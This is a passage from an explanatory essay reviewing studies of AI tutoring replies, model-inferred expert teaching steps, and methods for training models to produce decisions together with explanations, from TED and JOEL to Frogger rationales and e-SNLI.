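Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4, a leading model at the time, reply to students' mistakes under four conditions. In one, it replied directly. In the other three, it first received the teachers' three decisions for that conversation, made its own three decisions from the menus, or received three decisions picked at random. Other teachers, recruited online, rated each reply against the novice tutor's original from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), without knowing who had written it.

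| Reply written by | Preferred | Useful | Caring | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert teachers | 1.26 | 1.19 | 0.86 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4, no decisions | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4, teachers' decisions | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4, its own decisions | 1.02 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4, random decisions | 0.32 | 0.36 | −0.13 | 0.26 |

(The overall score also includes how human the reply sounded.)

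The teachers' decisions raised the preference rating by 76 percent, which is the paper's headline result. But GPT-4 did just as well when it made the decisions itself. What it lacked was apparently the habit of making these three judgements before replying, since it could make them well enough once it had the menus. The random condition shows that the choices still have to suit the student. (The abstract puts the damage from random decisions at 97 percent and the introduction at 67 percent. The ratings in the table fit the lower figure.)

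The framework also misses part of what makes expert teachers' replies good, because those replies scored higher than anything GPT-4 wrote, even when its prompt included the same teachers' decisions. The framework didn't help every model either. Llama-2's overall rating fell from 0.53 to 0.49 when it was given the teachers' decisions, and GPT-3.5 did worse with its own decisions than with none.

In the exchange about 15 − 6, GPT-4 congratulated the student on the wrong answer when it was given no decisions. When given the teachers' decisions, it suggested splitting 15 into 10 and 5 and taking the 6 from the 10. The expert teacher counted down six numbers from 15, ending at 9, which could count as either helping the student or giving the answer away.

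### A trial with real students

Raters can prefer a reply that teaches children nothing. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of a tool built on Bridge. A tutor who is unsure how to respond presses a button in the chat window. The tool replaces names with placeholders, sends the recent messages and the lesson topic to GPT-4, and suggests three replies based on different strategies. The tutor can edit them, ask for new ones or pick another strategy from a menu.

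The trial ran for about seven weeks in spring 2024 and randomly assigned the tool to tutors rather than students. The analysis covers 783 tutors, 1,013 students and 4,136 sessions. The main outcome was whether students passed their exit tickets, short tests near the end of a session that they must pass to move on to the next topic. Students passed in 62 percent of sessions with tutors without the tool and 66 percent of sessions with tutors who had it.

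Tutors used the tool in only about 29 percent of the sessions where they had access to it. Assuming it made a difference only in those sessions, the researchers estimate that it raised their pass rate by 14 points. The gain for students of the lowest-rated tutors was 9 points, from 56 to 65 percent. That fits the idea that novices have the most to learn from experts, but a direct test found no significant difference in the effect between low-rated and high-rated tutors.

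The trial found no significant effect on end-of-year maths scores, which the researchers had originally registered as their main outcome. Students kept switching between tutors with and without the tool, so few had much exposure to it. The researchers estimate that a full year with the tool would raise scores by only 0.024 standard deviations, and that a trial would need about 16,000 students to detect this effect.

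The researchers also ran classifiers over the tutors' messages. Tutors with the tool had about 10 percent higher odds of asking students to explain their thinking. They had about 9 percent lower odds of offering generic encouragement, such as "That's a good try!", which the researchers count as a low-quality strategy.

The trial is good evidence that the tool helped students pass exit tickets. It is weaker evidence that the teachers' framework contributed, because no group of tutors got GPT-4 suggestions made without the framework. The tutors with the tool had some extra training, though the researchers think this mattered little. One of the researchers worked part-time for the tutoring company to build the tool into its platform.

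### Polanyi's claim

Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. He was describing tacit knowledge, which is what an expert can do but cannot fully put into words. Most people, for example, can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't say how they do it. If teachers respond to students' mistakes in a similar way, interviewing them won't reveal their whole strategy.

Cho and colleagues reason that this knowledge should still show up in what experts do. If so, a language model that reads enough of the teachers' replies might be able to state it for them. Companies could use this because they lose expertise when experienced staff leave, and many already store thousands of customer chats.

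### The steps GPT-4o inferred

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a later model than the one in the Bridge study, 320 of the 700 conversations. Each came with the novice's reply and the expert teacher's reply, but without the errors, strategies and intentions the teachers had recorded. The prompt asked the model to compare the replies and set out, step by step, the decisions that experts make before they respond. In one typical result, the steps were roughly these:

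1. Find the student's mistake.
2. Acknowledge the student's effort.
3. Explain the concept.
4. Ask probing questions.
5. Give an example that corrects the mistake.
6. Encourage another attempt.
7. Check that the student has understood.
8. End with praise and encouragement.

Unlike the teachers' framework, which consists of choices, this list is a fixed sequence of steps that a tutor would apply to every student in the same way. It doesn't distinguish a student who guessed from one who made a careless mistake, and it has no step for choosing between a hint and a full explanation. Steps 7 and 8 also come later in the lesson, although the prompt asked only about decisions made before the first reply.

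The list also poorly describes what the teachers wrote. One student said that Mike had 10 cookies left after starting with 4 and eating 3. The teacher praised the student for trying and suggested drawing 4 cookies and erasing 3. That reply covers only two or three of the steps on the list.

For comparison, Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write a list of steps without giving it any conversations. It produced nine, starting with identifying the mistake and including choosing a supportive tone. So the model could already produce plenty of general teaching advice, and some of the eight steps may come from that. In another version, they gave the model the conversations but required exactly three steps, as in the teachers' framework.

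### Scores for generated replies and for novices

In the first study, GPT-4o replied to 122 new mistakes using each kind of guidance. It then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human-sounding they were, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

The final sample in the second study was 456 people recruited online who had no experience of maths tutoring. Each read one kind of guidance and replied to five mistakes. Cho and colleagues subtracted the score of each novice's reply from that of the expert's reply to the same mistake, so a positive gap means the expert did better. This time the score averaged only usefulness and caring.

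| Guidance | Generated replies: points below those with the eight-step list | Novices' replies: expert-novice gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.716 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4o's list, no conversations | 0.284 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o's three steps from conversations | 0.093 | 0.463 |
| Teachers' framework | 0.246 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o's eight-step list from conversations | – | −0.088 |

(The researchers produced every list ten times and used all ten versions in the first study, so "eight-step list" stands for a set of similar lists there.)

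The inferred list beat the teachers' framework in both studies, by 0.246 points for generated replies and 0.517 for novices, both statistically significant differences. Cho and colleagues conclude that experts struggle to articulate what they know and that a model can do it for them. They regard this as new support for Polanyi.

After a few minutes of reading, novices appeared to do slightly better than the experts, with a gap of −0.088, but the margin of error runs from −0.784 to 0.607. In a simpler analysis without statistical adjustments, these novices scored 0.24 points below the experts but about 0.41 above novices who read the teachers' framework, so their advantage over the framework is the more reliable result.

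### Where the advantage came from

The 0.246-point advantage is the average of three differences. The inferred list scored higher than the teachers' framework by 0.448 on caring, 0.170 on usefulness and 0.119 on sounding human. Caring accounts for about 60 percent of the advantage, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The novices show the same pattern more strongly, with a lead of 0.818 on caring and no significant difference in usefulness.

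A plausible reason, offered by Cho and colleagues, is that acknowledging effort is the second step in the inferred list and very easy to do, whereas a novice using the teachers' framework may never pick "encourage the student" from its eleven strategies. About 60 percent of replies guided by the inferred list opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40 percent for the list that GPT-4o wrote without using conversations.

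This is awkward because novice tutors on the platform already wrote "good try" often. Wang and colleagues even searched for that phrase to find students' mistakes in the chats. In the trial of Tutor CoPilot, tutors with the tool did better while offering less generic encouragement. The two findings don't contradict each other, since a message can contain both praise and real help, but the scores may reward praise that does little for learning.

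Still, GPT-4o's habit reflects something the teachers regularly did. In five of the example replies that Wang and colleagues give, the teacher opens with praise such as "Great try!" before doing what the example is meant to illustrate, such as asking a question or giving a hint. The teachers' labels for these replies mention only the question or the hint, so the framework made the praise easy to miss.

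This was less clearly tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, since any of the teachers could have said "I praise the attempt first" if asked. It looks more like the reasons for the order of MYCIN's conditions, which nobody had thought to record. Praise also doesn't distinguish experts from novices here, because both groups offered it.

### GPT-4o as the judge

A bigger problem is that the original expert replies scored 0.675 points below the replies GPT-4o wrote with its inferred list and, by subtraction, only about 0.04 above those it wrote with no guidance. Human teachers in the Bridge study had rated expert replies much higher than GPT-4's unguided ones, at 1.02 compared with 0.51.

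The two studies used different models and scales, so GPT-4o may have written better unguided replies than GPT-4. But Cho and colleagues also changed the definition of usefulness to favour replies that lead students to correct themselves over replies that give the answer directly. The teacher who counted down from 15 to 9 would probably lose points under this definition, although counting down may be what a young child needs to see.

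A program can outperform the experts its rules were inferred from, because it applies the rules more consistently than they do. The guided replies' scores did vary less than those of the experts' replies. But if the judge gives experts and an unguided model almost the same scores, a high score is weak evidence that a list contains what experts know.

Cho and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of eight people experienced in tutoring maths, who together rated 40 replies. A rank correlation measures how similarly two judges order the same items, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relation. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the human average was 0.71 for the overall score, 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness. The people agreed well with one another about usefulness, so careless rating probably doesn't explain the lower figure. GPT-4o was therefore a better judge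 of caring than of usefulness, although usefulness matters more to a student who is struggling with subtraction.

This check supports GPT-4o's judgments of reply quality in general, but it doesn't confirm the main result. The researchers didn't ask the tutors whether the inferred list led to better replies than the teachers' framework, and 40 replies spread over all the conditions would have been too few to tell.

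### Advice from other sources

The researchers also had GPT-4o reply using advice that had nothing to do with these teachers.

| Advice | Points below replies with the inferred list |
|---|---|
| General tutoring tips (two sets) | No significant difference |
| Tips on tutoring writing, first set | 0.585 |
| The same tips with maths terms swapped in | 0.390 |
| Tips on tutoring writing, second set | 0.263 |
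| The same tips with maths terms swapped in | 0.208 |

General tips from a college website did as well overall as steps inferred from 320 conversations. The inferred steps scored 0.404 and 0.603 points higher on usefulness than the two sets of general tips, though one of those sets offset this with a higher score for caring. So the inferred steps did contain something useful about teaching maths that the general advice lacked. When Cho and colleagues let the model search all 420 conversations in Bridge's training set, instead of reading 320 in its prompt, the inferred steps also beat the general tips overall.

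The second set, a university's advice on helping people write in a second language, does more to undermine the comparison with the experts. It scored 0.263 points below the inferred list, while the teachers' framework for maths mistakes scored 0.246 below. With "writing" changed to "problem-solving" and similar substitutions, the advice scored slightly higher than the framework.

The framework was probably at a disadvantage because of its form, since advice about essays can hardly contain as much about subtraction errors as the work of four maths teachers. Cho and colleagues supplied the framework as three headings with lists of short options, without the examples that Wang and colleagues give for them, whereas the inferred steps were full sentences of instruction. In the Bridge study, GPT-4 also had to choose an error, a strategy and an intention before it replied, which raised its ratings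 considerably. Cho and colleagues prompted the model only for the reply, so it may never have made these choices.

The three-step version of the inferred list came from the same conversations as the eight-step list, but its format was closer to the framework's. Its lead over the framework was not statistically significant, and among novices it did no better than the framework. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that models need freedom to express what they find. It could equally mean that much of the eight-step list's success came from being longer and more explicit.

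### Fewer conversations and other models

If the model learns from the teachers' replies, more replies should help. Cho and colleagues repeated the first study with between 1 and 320 conversations. With one to three, scores were unstable and no higher than those of the experts' own replies. With many more, they settled well above that level. The researchers see this as a learning curve and as evidence that the model does more than copy the teachers' style, although a style can also take more than three examples to pick up. The list that GPT-4o wrote with no conversations scored about 0.39 points above the experts (again by subtraction), so the first few examples seem to have lowered the scores.

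Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, scored the same replies and produced similar results, so the findings don't depend only on GPT-4o's scoring. Cho and colleagues also repeated the whole first study with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using each to write the lists, write the replies and score them. The list inferred from conversations again beat the teachers' framework, but for both models it did not differ significantly from the list written without conversations.

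That result weakens the claim that the experts' behaviour was crucial. Nisbett and Wilson's test requires a report to do better than an outsider's guess, which here is the list written without conversations. GPT-4o's inferred list scored higher than that guess, but the newer models' inferred lists were not detectably better, possibly because those models' general knowledge of teaching was already good enough.

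The list inferred by Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, did no better than no guidance. Both the experts' own replies and the replies guided by their framework scored higher. Inferring a strategy from experts' behaviour therefore takes a capable model, though such a model may also depend less on seeing that behaviour.

### Asking experts and watching them

The interviews revealed why the teachers thought the student went wrong and what they hoped to achieve, which the replies don't show. A hint looks the same whether the teacher meant to diagnose the mistake or to correct it. The replies revealed a habit that had appeared in the interviews only as one option among many. Cho and colleagues' experiments show that a model can turn replies into advice that another model scores highly, but not that the advice describes how these teachers decide.

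The existing data would allow a more direct test. The teachers recorded their choices for all 700 conversations, including hundreds that GPT-4o never saw when it wrote its lists. Researchers could ask a model to infer a rule from some of the teachers' replies, such as "if the student guessed, simplify the question", and count how often the rule predicts the teachers' recorded choices on new mistakes. They could then compare its accuracy with that of a rule the teachers state themselves and a rule the model writes without seeing any replies. The eight-step list can't be tested this way because it never predicts one kind of reply over another.

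Prediction has limits too, because different strategies can lead to the same decisions. Suppose a model trained on a bank's files finds that officers refuse applicants with untidy forms more often than others who earn and owe the same. The officers' notes never mention untidiness, so the model has found something they left out. But perhaps most untidy forms come from one branch, and its strict manager is the reason for the refusals. The files alone may not show which explanation is right. A researcher could ask the officers about the pattern, since they may recognise a habit they would never have volunteered, or show them the same file with a tidy form and see whether they still refuse.

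## Training a model to give a decision and its explanation

A bank with files, decisions, notes and some idea of the patterns behind the notes can use them to train a machine. It can train a single model that reads a file and produces both the decision and the explanation, or keep its existing system and train a second model that reads the file and the decision and adds an explanation. Researchers have built both kinds, with explanations ranging from items on a short list to freely worded sentences.

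### Two objectives

Training needs a quantity to maximise. For a model that produces both outputs, it is the probability the model gives to the experts' decisions and explanations, added up (as logarithms) over all the training cases:

maximise Σ log *p*(*y*, *e* | *x*)

A separate explainer receives the decision and doesn't have to predict it, so *y* moves to the other side of the bar:

maximise Σ log *p*(*e* | *x*, *y*)

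The two are connected, because the probability of a decision and an explanation together is the probability of the decision times the probability of the explanation given that decision:

*p*(*y*, *e* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) · *p*(*e* | *x*, *y*)

Suppose a joint model reads a new loan file and gives a probability of 0.35 to "refuse, repayments above the limit", 0.25 to "refuse, missed payments" and 0.40 to "approve, affordable". The total probability of refusal is 0.60, so if the bank refuses, the probability that the repayment limit is the right explanation is 0.35 / 0.60 = 0.58. A joint model can therefore also explain a decision that someone else has made. However, picking the most probable pair would mean approving the loan, even though refusal is more probable overall, because the probability of refusal is split between two reasons. A designer can avoid this by adding up the probabilities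 for each decision, choosing the more probable decision and then choosing its explanation.

With the joint objective, explanations can improve the decisions because the same weights produce both. But the bank has to replace its current system and needs notes on the cases used for training. The second objective works with any decision-maker, including a closed commercial product or a person, and leaves the decisions unchanged. The explainer also writes a reason for any decision it receives, so if it were given the second applicant's file and the word "approve", it would write a reason for approving her. Neither formula has a term for what produced *y*, so neither ensures that the explanation is faithful, as a later section shows.

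### TED

The simplest joint model is TED, which Hind and colleagues built around a fixed list of explanations. An expert attaches one item from the list to each training case, and a program merges the decision and the explanation into a single label. Here is how that would look for some of the bank's applicants, with a few invented details:

| Applicant | Repayments (% of income) | Missed payments last year | Decision | Explanation | Combined label |
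|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 0 | Refuse | Above limit | Refuse/limit |
| Second | 45 | 0 | Refuse | Above limit | Refuse/limit |
| Fourth | 30 | 3 | Refuse | Missed payments | Refuse/missed |
| Fifth | 48 | 2 | Refuse | Above limit | Refuse/limit |
| Sixth | 25 | 0 | Approve | Affordable | Approve/affordable |

An ordinary classifier would learn two classes from this table, "refuse" and "approve". TED gives it three, each combining a decision with an explanation. Any classification algorithm can learn these combined labels because it treats them like any other class. If a new applicant would spend 47 percent of her income on repayments and missed one payment, the classifier should output "Refuse/limit", which the program splits back into a decision and an explanation. The classifier can only output pairs that occur in the table, so it will never pair an approval with missed payments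 as the explanation, as two separate classifiers could.

Only the fifth applicant's row shows any strategy, because she has both problems and the officer chose to cite the limit. With enough rows like hers, the classifier would learn which reason takes priority, even though nobody wrote the priority down.

TED's explanations have no slots for values. The output is "above limit", without the 47 or the 40, and a separate program would have to look these up and check that 47 exceeds 40. Hind and colleagues also allow reasons that aren't stated in terms of the features, such as "loan information is not trustworthy", and these give the program no values to look up.

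The researchers found no datasets with suitable explanations, so they generated the explanations from rules. In the first experiment, a program labelled 4,520 tic-tac-toe positions with a preferred move and one of four reasons. The preferred move completed a row if possible ("win"), otherwise blocked the opponent ("block"), otherwise made two in a row ("threat"), and otherwise took an empty square ("empty"). Nine squares and four reasons give 36 combined labels.

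The second experiment used about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home. Two rules described the good borrowers. One required at least 23 satisfactory accounts, an outside risk score of at least 70 and card-type debt of at most 63 percent of the credit available. The other applied to people with fewer satisfactory accounts and required a higher risk score. The explanation for a bad borrower consisted of the rule that applied to her and which of its limits she broke, which is another form of the officers' limit pattern.

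| Task | Decisions correct, trained without explanations | Decisions correct, trained with explanations | Explanations correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 96.5% | 97.4% | 96.3% |
| Loan repayment | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

Adding explanations didn't make the decisions less accurate, though it was reasonable to worry that it would, since the model had to choose among more classes. I would not read much into the improvements. In tic-tac-toe, the test set was a tenth of the positions, so the gain of 0.9 percentage points is about four positions.

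The loan figures are even less informative about real loans. The two rules correctly predicted whether applicants would repay only 72 percent of the time, and TED requires explanations and decisions that always agree. Hind and colleagues therefore changed the outcome wherever it contradicted the rules, which must have affected roughly 28 percent of the applications. The classifier then only had to rediscover two short rules from thousands of examples of their output. The researchers acknowledge that the accuracies may be "artificially high". Loan officers who disagree with each other, or who judge similar applications differently from one day to the next, would be much harder to learn from.

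One of their suggestions is useful even to a bank that never trains such a model. Cases with the same explanation should have similar features, so a case that is very different from the others is worth checking. For example, an applicant refused as "above limit" whose repayments are 30 percent of income would stand out.

### Several reasons at a time

A card payment can look suspicious for several reasons at once. If each of 12 reasons can be present or absent, TED would need up to 8,192 labels to pair every combination with each of two decisions. *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) describes JOEL, a neural network for detecting payment fraud that avoids this by predicting each reason separately. The reasons are concepts from a list the researchers drew up with fraud analysts, including "suspicious email", "high speed ordering"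 and "good customer history".

The network's first layers process the details of the payment. The next layer, called the semantic layer, produces the concepts, and the last layer computes the fraud decision from the semantic layer's output. This reverses the order in the earlier formula, so that the model is roughly *p*(*e* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *e*), with the explanation first and the decision based on it. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

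total error = error in the decision + error in the concepts

The decision error passes back through the semantic layer, so training adjusts that layer both to match the analysts' concepts and to help catch fraud. Balayan and colleagues concede that the network need not use the concepts' meaning when it decides.

They trained 71 versions of JOEL and 71 of a plainer network that produces the decision and the concepts side by side. With each version set to wrongly flag 3 percent of legitimate payments, the best JOEL version caught 22.8 percent of the fraud and the best plain version caught 20.0 percent, although some plain versions were better at predicting concepts. Putting the concepts before the decision seems to have improved the decision here.

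### Labels borrowed from an old rule system

JOEL needs concept labels for more payments than analysts can label by hand. The online retailer that provided the data already had fraud rules, so the researchers matched these rules to concepts, making about 300 matches, which specialists checked. For instance, a rule that fires when a user has tried several cards in a week was matched to both "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". A program could then label 9.3 million payments by the rules they had triggered.

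Three analysts also reviewed 1,561 payments and marked the concepts they had noticed. The researchers used 1,000 of these payments to continue the network's training and tested it on the other 561. For some of the concepts, the table shows the chance that the network scores a payment with the concept above one without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Concept | Tested on rule-based labels | Tested on analysts' labels, before feedback | Tested on analysts' labels, after feedback |
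|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Suspicious IP address | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious payment | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Good customer history | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Mean of all 12, as published | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The paper's main result is that expert feedback improved the explanations by 13.57 percent, the relative increase in the mean score from 0.5393 to 0.6125. However, the 12 published values average 0.533 before feedback and 0.597 after, an increase of about 12 percent. Two concepts, suspicious items and suspicious IP addresses, account for nearly nine tenths of the increase. Four concepts got worse, and four ended up below 0.5, which means the network tended to rank payments in the wrong order for those concepts.

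The fall from 0.84 to 0.54 matters more than the recovery. Balayan and colleagues conclude that the network generalised from the borrowed labels, but before it had the analysts' feedback, it did little better than guessing on their labels. It had apparently learned when the old rules fire, but analysts look at payments differently. The network probably did so badly on concepts such as "good customer history" because few of the rules concerned legitimate behaviour.

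The analysts who taught the model also made mistakes. In a small check, their own decisions were right 60 to 64 percent of the time, and they needed at least 50 percent to take part. Balayan and colleagues suspect that the three analysts understood some concepts differently, and suggest keeping only feedback on which several analysts agree. That would give cleaner labels, but it would also discard any reason that only the best analyst noticed.

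JOEL has to replace the existing fraud detector. The follow-up paper *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to add concept explanations to any classifier through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another.

### Explaining the steps of a plan

Some decisions only make sense as part of a sequence. In the blocks world, a standard test problem in AI, a planning program has to rearrange stacks of blocks on a table by moving one block at a time. Moving a red block onto the table may achieve nothing in itself, but it frees a green block underneath.

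Researchers at the University of Ljubljana recorded people explaining their moves as they solved such problems, converted the explanations into a form suitable for machine learning, and trained a classifier on them. Their planner works out the moves by its own method, and the classifier selects an explanation for each step. This is the second objective, *p*(*e* | *x*, *y*), where *e* is a type of explanation. Volavšek's (2021) master's thesis, *Razlaga v umetni inteligenci na podlagi strojnega učenja iz človeških razlag* ("Explanation in artificial intelligence based on machine learning from human explanations"), also treats explainable planning in the blocks world.

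For example, the types might be "this block was in the way of block B" and "this block can now go to its final place". The classifier would choose between them, and a program would fill in B from the plan. The classifier would then learn the explanation strategy, which is the choice of type, separately from the patterns themselves. The explanations are also easy to check because the planner records the whole plan. If the explanation is that the red block was in the way of the green one, a program can confirm that red stood on green and that green moves later.

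The Ljubljana researchers describe their work as the first to apply machine learning from human explanations to explainable planning. The blocks world suits the method unusually well because there are few reasons to move a block. Extending the method to delivery schedules or treatment plans would require many more types of explanation and recordings.

### A frog that gives reasons

In the arcade game Frogger, the player guides a frog across a road full of cars and then over a river on floating logs. Upol Ehsan, Brent Harrison, Mark Riedl and their colleagues trained a network to explain the frog's moves in ordinary sentences, rather than choosing explanations from a fixed list.

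*Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) treats explaining a move in a game as translation from a string of symbols into a sentence. The symbols describe the board before the move, the move itself and the board after it. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the string into numbers, and another, the decoder, uses them to write the sentence one word at a time. A mechanism called attention lets the decoder give more weight to the relevant parts of the board. Because the input includes the board after the move, the explanation can mention an outcome that had not yet happened when the frog moved.

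Twelve players recorded themselves thinking aloud and matched their remarks to their moves, producing 225 pairs. That was far too few to train on, so the researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generate similar sentences for any situation in the game. They trained the network on the grammar's sentences and tested whether it produced the right kind of sentence in situations it hadn't seen. It did so 78 percent of the time on a board with few obstacles, 69 percent on a medium one and 80 percent on a crowded one. Always choosing the most common kind would have been right 17 to 20 percent of the time. As with TED, the test shows that a network can relearn rules people wrote.

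Ehsan and colleagues then asked 53 people to imagine living under a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch their food. Three robots moved in exactly the same way. The first gave rationales from the network, the second only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third printed numbers for how valuable each move was. Participants ranked the first robot first most often and the third robot last most often, and all the differences were statistically significant. One participant said the first robot "felt like a friend". The comparison was weak, since neither of the other robots gave a reason in words.

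### Two thousand spoken explanations

Writing a grammar takes a lot of work, so the team next collected enough real explanations to do without one. For *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) modified Frogger to pause for ten seconds after each move. The microphone switched on, the player explained the move, and software transcribed the explanation on screen for the player to correct. Players could press a button to reuse their last explanation if they repeated a move, and at the end they could step through the game and revise their explanations. Sixty players explained more than 2,000 moves in total, spending about 36 minutes each.

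The researchers call this a think-aloud protocol, but it doesn't quite meet Ericsson and Simon's standards because the players had to give reasons for a move they had already made. The delay of only seconds helps, but some of what they said may have been justification rather than a report of what they had been thinking.

The network had the same basic design as before. According to Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, in *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, its input was 261 symbols for the board, the frog's position and the remaining lives, and it had 1,104 words to write with. The researchers trained it in two versions:

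- The focused-view version saw only a square of seven by seven cells around the frog. For a move to the right, it explained that there were cars to the left and in front.
- The complete-view version saw the whole board, with a fifth of the cells blanked out at random during training so that it wouldn't latch onto accidental details. For the same move, it explained that the frog would be nearer the centre and have more time to react to cars from either side.

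One complete-view rationale mentions waiting until "the laws are aligned", where "laws" should be "logs". The speech recogniser had presumably misheard some players, and the network reproduced the mistake in a sentence that otherwise reads like a good explanation.

### What people made of the rationales

In the first user study, 128 people watched five moves. Each move came with a rationale from the network, a random one from the players' recordings, and one that three researchers had picked as the best available. Participants rated all three on whether they inspired confidence in the frog's ability, sounded human, justified the move and made it understandable. The network's rationales scored well above the random ones on all four counts and below the hand-picked ones.

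Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that a random explanation of a different move is a weak baseline. The moves in the videos also came from human players, so the network was explaining decisions that no machine had made. People still used its sentences to judge how capable the frog was. The second objective allows this because an explainer trained on it needs no information about who or what made the decision.

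The complete-view rationales got higher ratings than the focused-view ones, but each participant saw only one style. A second study therefore had 65 people compare the two styles directly. The published counts cover 63 of those people.

| Which style would you prefer? | Focused view | Complete view |
|---|---|---|
| For confidence that the frog can do its task | 15 | 48 |
| From a robot that has made a mistake | 17 | 46 |
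| From a robot that did something unexpected | 18 | 45 |

Participants liked the longer rationales because they seemed to show planning. One said that knowing the frog's plans "would allow me to catch mistakes earlier before it makes them". A rationale would help in this way if it described a plan, but it might not. The team had found that a program could learn to play Frogger well from only the cells near the frog. If such a program moved the frog, the complete-view network could produce an explanation that mentions a truck outside those cells, and most people would prefer that explanation.

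Ehsan and colleagues define a rationale as what a person might say in the same situation, and write that their method gives up an accurate view of the decision in exchange for speed. This seems a fair trade for a companion in a video game, but it is a bad one for the robot that has made a mistake, because participants wanted the explanation so they could fix the fault.

### Free-text explanations as training data

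Two thousand explanations of one game can't teach a network much about anything else. The e-SNLI dataset, which Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues released in 2018, is over 250 times larger. *LITEX* later sorted its sentence pairs into eight categories. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) count 549,367 training examples in e-SNLI, each with a decision and an explanation in a person's own words. In one example, the premise describes a baby playing with a guitar, and the hypothesis is "A blonde baby." The decision is neutral, and the explanation is "Not all babies are blonde."

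The most direct way researchers used this material was to train a language model to write the answer and the explanation together, which is the first objective with free text in place of TED's list. Another way was to have the model write an explanation first and then use it to decide. In a more elaborate version, the model writes one explanation for each possible answer (why it might be entailment, contradiction or neutral) and then chooses among the three.

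Hase and Bansal reviewed studies that trained models to write explanations as an extra output, and report that none found an improvement in the accuracy of the models' answers. They also report that generating explanations before deciding hadn't brought lasting gains. They find it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without this affecting its answers. If learning to explain doesn't change a model's decisions, the two abilities may have little to do with each other inside the model.

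A third use is to give the model a person's explanation of the case along with the case itself. This raises accuracy, but often because the explanation all but reveals the answer. For example, a person who writes "Not all babies are blonde" has already done the reasoning that leads to the answer "neutral".

### When explanations improve decisions

Hase and Bansal avoid that problem by giving the model explanations of other cases. A search model finds old explanations that look relevant to the new case, and a classifier reads them together with the case. If *e* is now an explanation of some earlier case, the probability of an answer is

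*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*, *e*) · *p*(*e* | *x*)

where the sum covers the explanations that the search found, and *p*(*e* | *x*) is the weight it gives to each. A loan officer does something similar when she looks up how colleagues explained their decisions on comparable files.

To find out when this works, they invented a task they fully controlled. Each case is a list of 20 numbers. One list, for example, starts with 962 and 1. 962 is a code for two pairs of numbers, (80, 40) and (17, 27). The 1 means that only the first pair counts, so the answer is "yes" if the list has more 80s than 40s. An explanation gives the code and its two pairs. Without one, a model has to work out from examples what each of 500 codes stands for.

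| Training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5,000 cases without explanations | about 62% |
| 50,000 cases without explanations | 87% |
| 5,000 cases with explanations to search | over 98% |

Here a model trained on 5,000 explained cases did better than one trained on 50,000 unexplained cases. But the result depended on the code at the start of each list, which the search could use to find the right explanation. When the researchers removed the code, accuracy fell from 98.6 to 54.7 percent.

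They then tried the method on e-SNLI and on two datasets about relations between things mentioned in a sentence, such as who is married to whom.

| Dataset (full training set) | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Margin of error on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.06% | 91.41% | ±0.79 |
| SemEval | 76.94% | 76.91% | ±2.24 |
| TACRED | 88.29% | 88.59% | ±0.71 |

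None of the differences is statistically significant, and smaller training sets gave similar results. On TACRED, however, just increasing the number of unexplained examples from 5,000 to 10,000 added a statistically significant 1.28 points. The two relation datasets are a hard test because they have only 203 and 169 explanations for thousands of cases. But every training case in e-SNLI has an explanation, so a shortage of explanations can't account for the result there.

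Hase and Bansal list six conditions for the method to work. The explanations must contain something the model can't already work out from the case, be relevant to other cases, be easy to find, and be in a form the model can interpret. The last two conditions are that the search model and the classifier must each be reasonably good before the other can learn from it. The explanation "Not all babies are blonde" may fail several of these conditions, because the model probably knows it already and it helps with very few other sentence pairs.

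The bank's notes might help more. An explanation that cites the 40 percent limit gives a model a policy that it couldn't have read elsewhere and that applies to thousands of other files. The benefit would shrink as the number of files grows, because with enough decisions a model can infer the limit from them alone.

### The postcode again

One reason to collect explanations is to stop a model from deciding on the wrong grounds. Hase and Bansal also tested whether explanations do this. In some of their training data, the irrelevant pair of numbers always pointed to the same answer as the relevant pair. In the test data, the two pairs often pointed to different answers, so only a model that compared the relevant pair could do well.

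The explanations didn't help. Accuracy stayed at around 75 percent, which is what a model would get by answering "yes" whenever either pair indicated that answer. Shortening the explanations to just the pair that counted made no difference. The shortened explanations failed even when the two pairs were unrelated in training, although the full explanations raised accuracy above 99 percent in that case. A person would read two numbers after the list as an instruction to compare them, but this model treated them as more numbers in the list.

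The bank could run into the same difficulty. Suppose that in its old files, nearly everyone above the 40 percent limit also lived in a postcode with many defaults. A model could fit the officers' decisions using either fact, and training it on notes that cite repayments wouldn't necessarily make it use the right one. It could learn to write those notes while still deciding by postcode. A safer remedy is to add cases where the two facts disagree, such as people above the limit who live in postcodes with few defaults. The bank can create some by editing existing files and asking officers to decide them.

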